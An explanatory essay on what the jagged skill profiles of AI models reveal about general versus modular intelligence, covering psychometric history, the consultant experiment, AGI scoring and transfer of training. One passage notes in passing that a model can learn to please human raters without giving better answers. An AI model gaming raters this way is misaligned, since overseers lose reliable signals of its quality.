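# What the uneven skills of AI models show about general and modular intelligence

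## Two views of intelligence and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word of a passage. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The skills that result are uneven. One model can do well at work that takes people years to learn and badly at something most people find easy. A jagged profile is a pattern of this kind, in which one system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find about equally hard. (The similar phrase "jagged frontier", from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants, means the irregular boundary between tasks where AI help improves work and tasks where it worsens it.)

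People interpret this evidence in roughly two ways. On the general-capacity view, one underlying ability drives performance on most intellectual tasks, and a weak spot is a gap in that otherwise broad ability. On the modular view, intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, each built or learned largely on its own, so uneven skills are to be expected. Psychologists have argued about the same two views of the human mind for over a century, but Krakauer (2026) remarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the debate about AI has made little reference to theirs. People debating AI keep making several mistakes that the older debate had already exposed.

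### One ability behind many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman first put the general-capacity view in measurable form. In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, he compared schoolchildren's results across very different activities using correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. At one preparatory school, Spearman had rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two musical pitches apart. Every pair of rankings correlated positively, from 0.40 for music and pitch to 0.83 for classics and French.

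Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw, in differing degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This wording allows for more than one shared function. Spearman set aside the question of what the function was, and wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted the law even as a general principle. The claim also left room for special abilities, since about a quarter of what two Latin exercises had in common was specific to Latin and not shared with two French exercises.

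In this tradition, the positive manifold is the finding that scores on different tests all correlate positively across the people (or models) tested. The general factor, usually written *g*, is the single statistical dimension that best summarizes those correlations. Statisticians compute it as the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the common variation as possible. This factor describes the scores, and whether anything in the head corresponds to it is a separate question. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) treats the statistical description as well established and the question of what underlies it as wide open. Psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, but none has won general acceptance as the single cause of *g*.

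### Separate abilities, and two senses of "modular"

Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, objected that one common factor was rarely enough. In a set of nine tests, the verbal ones formed one cluster and the practical ones (mazes, picture completion) formed another. Thurstone wanted to name each cluster and treat them as related abilities. He later settled on seven abilities, including space, word fluency and number facility, according to New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone*. But he did not deny the positive manifold. The two clusters correlated, and one factor could always be made conspicuous, although its exact definition shifted with the choice of tests. The number of factors to use is also partly a matter of convenience, much as a physicist can describe a movement by one arrow or by its components along three axes.

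In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a stronger kind of separateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks of a Fodor module, including a narrow subject matter, automatic and fast operation, and characteristic ways of breaking down. The central one is informational encapsulation, which means the module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor thought perception and language worked this way and reasoning did not. Later theorists such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers loosened the definition of a module and extended it to reasoning and planning, a position known as massive modularity. So a reader who takes uneven skill at mathematics and programming as a sign of modules agrees with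 them or with Thurstone rather than with Fodor.

The word "modular" is also ambiguous. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) traces the ambiguity to the old psychology of mental faculties, in which a "faculty" could be either a capacity or the underlying structure that produces it. People can play chess, balance checkbooks and book flights, but nobody supposes they have a separate mental organ for each. For AI, the useful distinction is between distinct parts inside the system and skills acquired separately.

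A neural network, the kind of program that underlies a language model, is a large web of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Suppose a network learns chess from chess games and French from French text, and training on one does not improve the other. Its skills are then modular in the sense of separate acquisition, even if both use the same connections and no one could identify a chess part. Conversely, a model that uses a calculator program for arithmetic has a distinct part, but this doesn't show how it acquired its other skills.

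Evidence about one sense is therefore not evidence about the other. People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning (reported in Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). If he is right, language models lack one kind of internal part that people have, but they could still have learned most of their skills one at a time.

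### Why a general factor need not be a cause

Correlations among all the tests do not prove that a single thing causes them. Shalizi points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that any set of positively correlated measurements must, algebraically, have a leading factor on which every measurement counts positively. This factor is often large. When Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them, one factor described 47% of the variation on average.

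The oldest rival explanation is overlapping samples, which Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman's, first put forward in the 1910s. Imagine that the mind has a great many small, independent abilities and that each test calls on a large handful of them. Two tests will correlate to the extent that their handfuls overlap. Shalizi simulated a variant with 11 tests and 2,766 abilities, all statistically independent of one another. Only three of the abilities entered into every test. Yet in scores for a thousand simulated people, a single factor described nearly half the variation, and the data passed a standard check for having just one factor. (That run was on the high side; the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.)

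Thomson's account has also drawn criticism. Some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, which is odd if *g* reflects how many small abilities a test samples. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific skill, where overlapping samples would suggest a broader loss. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes the more basic objection that Thomson let every small ability contribute, in principle, to any test, so his supposed alternative to general intelligence is general intelligence cut into pieces. This objection has some merit, because the pieces are reusable across tasks, which is a form of generality. But Thomson's model has no single quantity to raise or lower, and improving one piece helps only the tests that use it. More correlations will not settle whether Thomson or Spearman was right, since Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found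 a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

A third explanation is that mental abilities may correlate because they improve one another, which requires neither a common cause nor shared pieces. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to a lake, where clean water, plant life and fish numbers can each improve the others. If these correlate across a group of lakes, an ecologist doesn't need to posit a hidden "lake quality" to explain it.

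In their model each ability *x* grows towards its own limit *K*, and every other ability gives it a push. With two abilities and a push of equal strength *M* in both directions (*M* below 1), growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁.

Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + M·K₂)/(1 − M²), and the same for x₂ with the limits swapped, so each finished ability depends on both limits. If the limits are independent across people and vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.55 when M is 0.3. The model therefore produces a positive manifold without a general ability. The correlation disappears when M is zero.

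None of this rules out a general ability. Shalizi compares the evidence for one to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. The correlations among AI models' scores are strongly positive, but they have other possible explanations that psychologists did not have to consider. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping text, that later models are better at nearly everything, and that companies optimize for the benchmarks (fixed sets of test items used to score and compare models).

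### A jagged profile and a perfect correlation

The most common mistake in this area is to treat a jagged profile as evidence against a general factor. Some invented scores illustrate why this is a mistake.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Model B | 65 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 30 | 15 |

Every row of the table is jagged. Model C, for example, is excellent at coding and very bad at jokes. Yet coding and joke scores correlate perfectly across the three models. The coding scores differ from their average by −25, 0 and +25, and the joke scores differ from theirs by −5, 0 and +5. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 250. Dividing by the square root of 1,250 × 50 (the two sums of squared differences), which is also 250, gives a correlation of exactly 1. Every other pair of skills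 also has a correlation of 1, and a single general factor accounts for all the variation in the table.

Suppose three models score (60, 50), (55, 55) and (50, 60) on two tasks. These profiles are too flat to call jagged. The differences from average are +5, 0 and −5 on the first task and −5, 0 and +5 on the second, so the correlation between the tasks is −1.

How uneven one system's skills are is a separate question from whether skills correlate across systems. Correlation ignores each test's average and the spread of its scores, which are what make a profile jagged. A correlation also requires several systems, so one model's failures cannot show that the positive manifold, the tendency of skills to correlate positively, is absent. From Model A to Model C, every skill improves, but the gap between coding and jokes grows from 35 points to 75.

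Judging whether a model's skills are uneven requires a way to compare difficulty across tasks. A score of 90 on coding and 30 on visual puzzles means little by itself, since harder coding questions could bring the 90 down to 30. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest ordering tasks by difficulty and plotting a system's success against it. They count a system as general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it, whatever that level is, and as specialized if its successes are scattered across levels. By this definition, a weak system can be more general than a strong one. Musser draws the same contrast between pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

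Task difficulty is usually judged by what people find hard. That is reasonable for finding out which human jobs a machine can do, but it is a less reliable guide to the nature of intelligence. People find long multiplication hard and recognizing a friend's face easy, and this reflects human brains and schooling as much as the tasks themselves. Uneven performance on this human scale shows that a model's order of difficulty differs from ours. A single general ability developed through unfamiliar training could produce that difference, and so could many separate skills.

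### Where the views come apart

Neither profiles nor correlations can decide between the two views, so the better test is how a model performs after new training or on a task it has not seen. The most direct case is transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another.

| | General-capacity view | Modular view |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Training on one demanding kind of task improves others, including some that look quite unlike it. | Gains stay close to the practised task and fade quickly as tasks become less similar. |
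| New tasks | Results on familiar tasks are a good forecast of results on unfamiliar ones. | Strong models may fail an unfamiliar task until someone trains them for it. |
| Closing gaps | Weak skills rise along with overall ability, often without work aimed at them. | Each gap closes on its own schedule, when developers supply data or practice for it. |

These are the pure forms of the two views, and a mixed result is quite possible. If Thomson's picture fits AI models, training in coding should help other tasks in proportion to the small skills they share with it, such as keeping track of many conditions at once. If mutual reinforcement fits better, skills should help each other while they are developing, possibly more in one direction than in the other. A gap between two skills can widen even while one general ability lifts every skill, as in the invented scores, so the more useful test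 is whether the weak skill improves at all when nobody has trained it.

Which view is right affects how fast AI could advance. Developers can most easily improve models on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the results, so a model can learn by trial and reward. If those gains carry over to everything else, progress across most intellectual work could be quick. Otherwise, each kind of work will need its own data and its own way of judging success, and slow progress on the work that is hardest to judge will delay the rest.

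## What has been observed, from 2023 to late 2026

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy, ran with outside researchers in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. *Organization Science* published a revised version with somewhat different figures in 2026.

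The participants were 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's staff at their level. Everyone first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline for individual skill. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts.

About half the consultants (385) worked on a new product. They had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and complete 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a business case, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. Details in the interviews led to a different answer than the spreadsheet alone, although the spreadsheet looked complete.

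Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) give these averages in the revised version:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product: share of tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

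On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work, did it about 25% faster and scored 32% higher for quality. The working paper, which used two graders per answer instead of the revised version's three, reported a quality gain of more than 40%. Experts in shoe design later regraded all 18 tasks, and their scores imply a gain of 36% to 39%. Every set of graders found a large improvement, though its size depended on who graded the answers.

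Consultants who used GPT-4 on the business case were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. Training in prompting didn't prevent this. The group that received it did worst, although chance could explain the difference between the two GPT-4 groups. But GPT-4 improved the writing in the same assignment. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated its users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

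Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would make an error, and tested several versions before settling on one. It was also the only task of its kind in the experiment. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that ordinary consulting work includes tasks on which AI misleads consultants, but not how common those tasks are.

The experiment also measured people using AI rather than AI alone. Most consultants with GPT-4 still reached the right answer, so many must have corrected the model or worked the case out themselves. The 19-point drop therefore reflects both the model's error and people's readiness to accept it. The claim that the two kinds of task are equally hard for people rests on the task designers' judgment, because one kind was graded out of ten and the other was marked right or wrong, so the scores can't be compared directly.

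The results also don't explain why GPT-4 missed the clues in the interviews. Either a weakness in a general ability to weigh evidence or the lack of one specific skill could produce these numbers.

### Failures anyone could spot

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the related phrase "jagged intelligence" in a July 2024 social media post of the same name. He used it to describe the odd fact that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but still fail at very easy ones. A leading model answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Models made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and ChatGPT counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

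*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's history, records that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied to Karpathy within minutes to point out the earlier phrase "jagged frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

Karpathy contrasted models that fail in these ways with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The examples show that the models' skills are jagged by human standards, but not that they are uncorrelated. Karpathy didn't think the failures were fundamental, and thought more work on training would deal with them.

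Letter counting has the clearest mechanical explanation. A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method for choosing the tokens, byte-pair encoding. In its basic form, the method starts from single characters and merges the pair of neighbors that appears together most often into a new token, repeating this step thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several.

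GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into three tokens, beginning with "str" and ending with "berry". The model receives these as three numbers, and the number for "berry" does not encode the token's two r's. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that counting them requires knowledge of how each token is spelled, which the model can only have learned indirectly from its training text. Someone who had heard a language all their life but never seen it written would have similar trouble. In the paper's test of 7,790 English words, GPT-4o miscounted the r's in a significant share.

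Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about the characters in words, found that success at counting depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and more weakly on how the tokenizer split the word. This suggests that models also had trouble keeping count.

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes the famous "strawberry" failure as patched, and now attributes the unevenness mainly to what developers can check and choose to train. The fix was narrow at first. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the most advanced models answered the original question correctly but could still fail on a made-up word or on "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the exact question. If so, a correct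 answer was weak evidence that a model could count letters in general.

### A profile across ten abilities

Lists of strange failures depend on what people happen to try. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure a model's full range of abilities. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of studies of how test scores correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and these into many narrow ones, so it accommodates both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's clusters.

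Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a hidden rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
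| Working memory | Reordering a short list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing and producing images, mental rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
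| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks most people do without effort, such as remembering the name of someone they met the day before. The model could use the text it was given, but did not keep learning from experience as people do. Developers worked around this by letting models read very long documents or connecting them to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and warn that a strength in one ability can hide a serious weakness in another.

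GPT-4's total is low partly because, by the paper's account, it could not process images or sound. All 20 points for visual and auditory processing, and 8 of the 10 for working memory, require one or the other. A blindfolded person would lose many of the same points without being any less intelligent. The zeros for memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning are more informative, since most of those tests required neither images nor sound.

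Between the two models, seven abilities improved, three stayed the same and none got worse. This pattern is not evidence for a general factor, because with only two models, any two abilities that both improved have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the reason they improved.

The totals also depend on debatable choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that human psychology settles which abilities to test, but not how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the abilities or add up the results. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend reporting the profile along with the total, because a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia. The choice of questions within a category matters too. GPT-5 received full credit for working with letters in October 2025, but ChatGPT was still making mistakes on variants of the "strawberry" question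 a month later.

### Gaps in taste and judgment

Mollick, whose consulting study had made the word "jagged" popular, was using it in a different sense by late 2026. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he had called the leading models "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in enough areas to matter but too unreliable to use without human expertise. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) applied the same label to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that November. This time he asked whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He answered "almost", and the remaining gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

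Some of the trials were unlike ordinary programming. Mollick asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for the keyboard. The model studied its existing software to learn how the lights and knob worked, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt. Asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the newsletter. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the trial before the model could run the business, so that ability remains untested.

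The gaps were clearest in a humanities project. The model rebuilt a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick's checks found no major errors, but the first version was joyless. When asked for something beautiful, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them by itself.

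These are one experienced user's impressions, without a comparison group. A miscounted letter is clearly an error, but Mollick is unsure how to interpret the Auden case. The model may have lacked taste or had different taste, or the instructions may have been too vague.

Earlier in 2026, Karpathy described similar problems in programming, one of the models' strongest areas. The code they wrote usually worked, but it could be bloated, repetitive and brittle. One model tried to credit customers' purchases by matching the email address used for payment to the one used for logging in, although the two can differ. Karpathy also asked repeatedly for a simpler version of a small program that trains a language model, without success. Simple errors also persisted. A leading model might recommend walking when someone asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash their car.

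### Test scores and freelance work

AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) have done worse at paid work than their answers to test questions might suggest. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. That same month, Hendrycks and colleagues reported full marks in mathematics for GPT-5.

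The two results are compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues measured cognitive abilities, not job skills, and did not present their total score as a direct forecast of automation. A freelance project can also require several abilities at once, so one weak ability can spoil the result. Some of the difference may come from companies tuning their models to well-known tests. Evaluators can check for this by rewording the questions.

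In 2024, anyone could find a gap in a model's skills within seconds, and the right answer was beyond dispute. By late 2026, the gaps Mollick found included a joyless course and a reading that overlooked what Auden had said about a poem. Such gaps are harder to measure, as is whether they have closed.

The gaps have also closed at very different rates. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 in mathematics and GPT-5 scored full marks two years later, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. An argument about the nature of intelligence that depends on one failure may therefore be out of date within a year or two, and the rate at which different gaps close is more durable evidence.

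## The case for a bundle of trained skills

The modular view has a simple explanation for why some gaps close quickly and others hardly at all. Each skill improves when developers train it, and the rest stay roughly where they were. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Models are strongest where developers have trained them hardest.
2. The gains carry over only weakly to other tasks.
3. If one general capacity lay behind the skills, the gains would carry over strongly.
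4. So the skills are largely separate.

Much of the material for this argument comes from Karpathy, whose 2024 post popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence". But Karpathy attributes the unevenness to how companies train models, and does not argue that models have mental modules. His account supports the conclusion in step 4 only with additional reasoning.

### From automatic checking to skill

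A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. It then learns from examples of good answers and from people's ratings of its own answers. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes these later stages as short. In 2025 companies added a much longer stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. For example, a model writes many attempted solutions to a programming problem, and a program runs each one against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the network's connections to make whatever led to the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with another problem. Models trained this way have learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to back up after a mistake, without being shown how to reason.

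Automatic checking allows this to happen on a large scale. A model can learn to please human raters without giving better answers, but tests of whether a program works are much harder to cheat, so companies can train for longer. According to Karpathy, they used computing power for this stage that they had meant for pretraining. The models of 2025 were about the same size as earlier ones but had far longer runs of reinforcement learning, and most of the year's progress came from those longer runs.

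In a November 2025 post, Karpathy gave three conditions for training a model on a task this way. The model must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt. Skill at any other task has to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed", from generalization, where what the model learned elsewhere happens to help.

Many tasks meet all three conditions and still get no attention. In an April 2026 talk at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy therefore added that the companies have to care about the task. They build more practice material for work that is worth money, such as programming, and they choose what goes into the pretraining text. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy's explanation is that someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data, though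 some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. His explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 was better at most other things too, so the example can't show how much of the gain came from the data. Measuring that would require a second GPT-4 trained without the chess data.

The car-wash question comes from the same talk. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy marveling that Opus 4.7 could reorganize a 100,000-line program and still suggest walking to the car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. That answer is easy to check, so difficulty in checking can't explain the failure. If training explains it, companies must have had little reason to train models on questions like this one.

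Karpathy's post about the talk also contains a "rough formula", in which a spike in capability is approximately verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula appears in a summary written by an AI model, which Karpathy posted with a note that it read fine. The edited transcript has no formula, only the looser combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Nobody has measured the four quantities, and they overlap, because economic value matters mainly by attracting training attention.

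This account is hard to test from outside because companies rarely publish what they trained a model on. Inferring heavy training from a strong skill, and then explaining the skill by that training, is circular. Publication dates sometimes provide independent evidence. Melanie Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Jagged Intelligence* that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training text ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. This is good evidence that exposure mattered, although it concerns memorized problems more than practiced skill.

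Some of the apparent peaks may also reflect which skills people have measured. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which AI gets good at tasks whose results are easy to check. Wei points out that almost every popular benchmark of the past decade was easy to check, and that one that wasn't would have struggled to catch on. Skills that are hard to check therefore have fewer scores. Karpathy has largely lost trust in benchmarks because companies can train on tasks very close to the test items, which raises the score without much improving related skills.

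Even so, the link between training and skill is probably real. But it is weak evidence for the modular view, because people also excel at what they practice. A violinist plays the violin better than the trumpet, which doesn't show that people lack general intelligence. Both views predict that training improves the trained skill, but they differ on how it affects other skills.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

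Researchers can get around the secrecy of AI companies by training a model from scratch, so that they know every training example. Bhatia (2026) did this in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, using the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid of 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board. Each symbol after that names the tile that moves next, and the full stop marks the end. A conventional program generated the sentences by solving a million randomly scrambled boards. A small model of the same type as ChatGPT then learned to predict the next symbol, and so the next move.

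The model made the same moves as the teaching program on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two more by another route and failed on the other two. Memorization can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few moves, then lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It failed in the same way when given a finished board, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so it wasn't guessing.

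The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. The model's training data therefore included almost no solutions that began with an easy board, though it included plenty of nearly finished puzzles, because every solution passes through a board one move from the end. The model had learned to continue solutions that began with a well-scrambled board, but it hadn't learned a rule like "stop when the tiles are in order" that works from any starting point.

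So a model can solve hard cases and fail easy ones purely because of which examples it saw. This model counts as specialized by Dhar and colleagues' definition, because it fails boards that are easier than ones it solves. That doesn't show that its skills are separate from one another, since it was trained on only one task and the experiment couldn't test whether training one skill improves another. The gap is also within a single skill, and one would expect a puzzle-solving module to handle the easy boards too. Large language models have read about far more than one puzzle, and might fill such a gap with something they learned elsewhere.

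### How far the gains carry over

In a March 2026 interview on the podcast No Priors, Karpathy said he thought that language models' gains in checkable fields were carrying over to other fields a little, but not by "a satisfying amount". He gave the example of jokes. When asked for one, models tend to say that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. Karpathy observed that models had told this joke three or four years earlier and were still telling it, although they could now work on a programming task for hours. When the host, Sarah Guo, asked whether being smarter at code was failing to make models smarter at jokes, he said he saw "some decoupling".

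Joke writing is a good example of a skill that nobody seems to have trained and that hasn't improved. But a model asked for a joke with no other instructions gives its default answer, which may not be the best it can write. A fairer test would be to ask successive models for jokes on unusual subjects and have people rate them without knowing which model wrote each one.

Programming offers a better comparison because the same task has a trained part and a neglected part. Models have become very good at writing code that works, but Karpathy still finds much of it bloated. He thinks the likely reason is that reinforcement learning has no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. If practice at making code work does so little to make it simple, that is stronger evidence of weak transfer than the jokes are. These are still one programmer's observations, made before the models of late 2026.

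Mitchell claims more broadly that in people, one skill often predicts ability at similar skills, but in AI it does not. One of her examples is an experiment at Apple, where researchers added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

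The models' failure on the kiwi problem is hard for both views to explain. Someone with a self-contained skill at arithmetic problems would ignore the kiwis' size, so the failure suggests that the models had learned something narrower than that skill. A list of failures also can't establish Mitchell's claim about prediction, which concerns correlations across models.

Sutskever's remark can also fit the general-capacity view, because if models generalize poorly everywhere, the cause could be a weakness in one general ability. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes, he argued that predicting text teaches a model about the world and about people's hopes and motivations, which does not sound like a bundle of separate skills.

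Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a theoretical reason why gains might stay local. They treat training as a fixed budget *B*, which the *m* skills divide among themselves:

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B.

A larger amount for coding leaves less for the other skills, so the improvement that the theory guarantees for them falls, unless skills help one another. Shu and Wei represent this effect with a number between −1 and 1 for each pair of skills. Training one skill improves the other if the number is positive and harms it if the number is negative. The two views differ on what these numbers are, and the paper has no experiments that measure them. The budget also doesn't prove that skills compete, because the amounts add up to *B* by definition, even if a single change to the model improves two skills at once.

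The evidence makes it believable that skill at checkable tasks transfers only weakly, at least for jokes and for elegance in code, but it doesn't show how weak the transfer is.

### What a general capacity would have to do

The argument also assumes that a general capacity would spread the gains widely. That depends on how large the capacity is. Suppose that a model's score on any task is the sum of a general ability and the effect of practice on that task:

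| | General ability | Practice at coding | Coding score | Joke score (no practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Later model | 13 | 70 | 83 | 13 |

In these invented figures, general ability grows by 30%, but a user would mostly notice that coding had improved a lot and jokes had barely changed. Weak transfer is therefore compatible with a general capacity that is still small.

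This gives the general-capacity view only limited support. In the example, practice accounts for 70 of the later model's 83 points in coding. A general ability exists, but it doesn't drive performance on most tasks, as the view claims it does. The reply is also worth little unless it comes with a prediction, such as that untrained skills will rise faster as models improve, because otherwise people can use it whatever happens.

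In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy argues that very different pressures shaped animals and language models, which may have left models with less general ability. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, which favors all-round competence, but a language model faces no such threat if it can't count the r's in "strawberry".

A deeper problem with the assumption is that a general capacity might make new skills easier to learn without improving untrained ones at all. A gifted student who spends a year on Latin won't know any more chemistry, but will probably pick it up quickly once lessons begin. Guo made a simpler version of this point on No Priors, saying that people can be very good at mathematics and still tell terrible jokes. Karpathy agreed, but replied that people describe better AI models as improving in every area automatically. The joke is fair evidence against that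 description, but much weaker evidence against a general ability to learn.

### From weak transfer to separate skills

Karpathy believes that models have something like this ability. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up a lot of knowledge, and it becomes intelligent by developing internal procedures for tasks such as learning from examples in the text it is given. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep this "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. A core that serves many kinds of task is close to what the general-capacity view describes, even if training then builds very uneven skills on top of it.

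He also sees no fundamental obstacle to better taste in code. Almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, and for writing, a panel of AI judges might be enough. If companies train models this way and the jokes improve, that would not prove that each skill needs its own training or that the skills share nothing. The training may have worked only because the model already knew so much.

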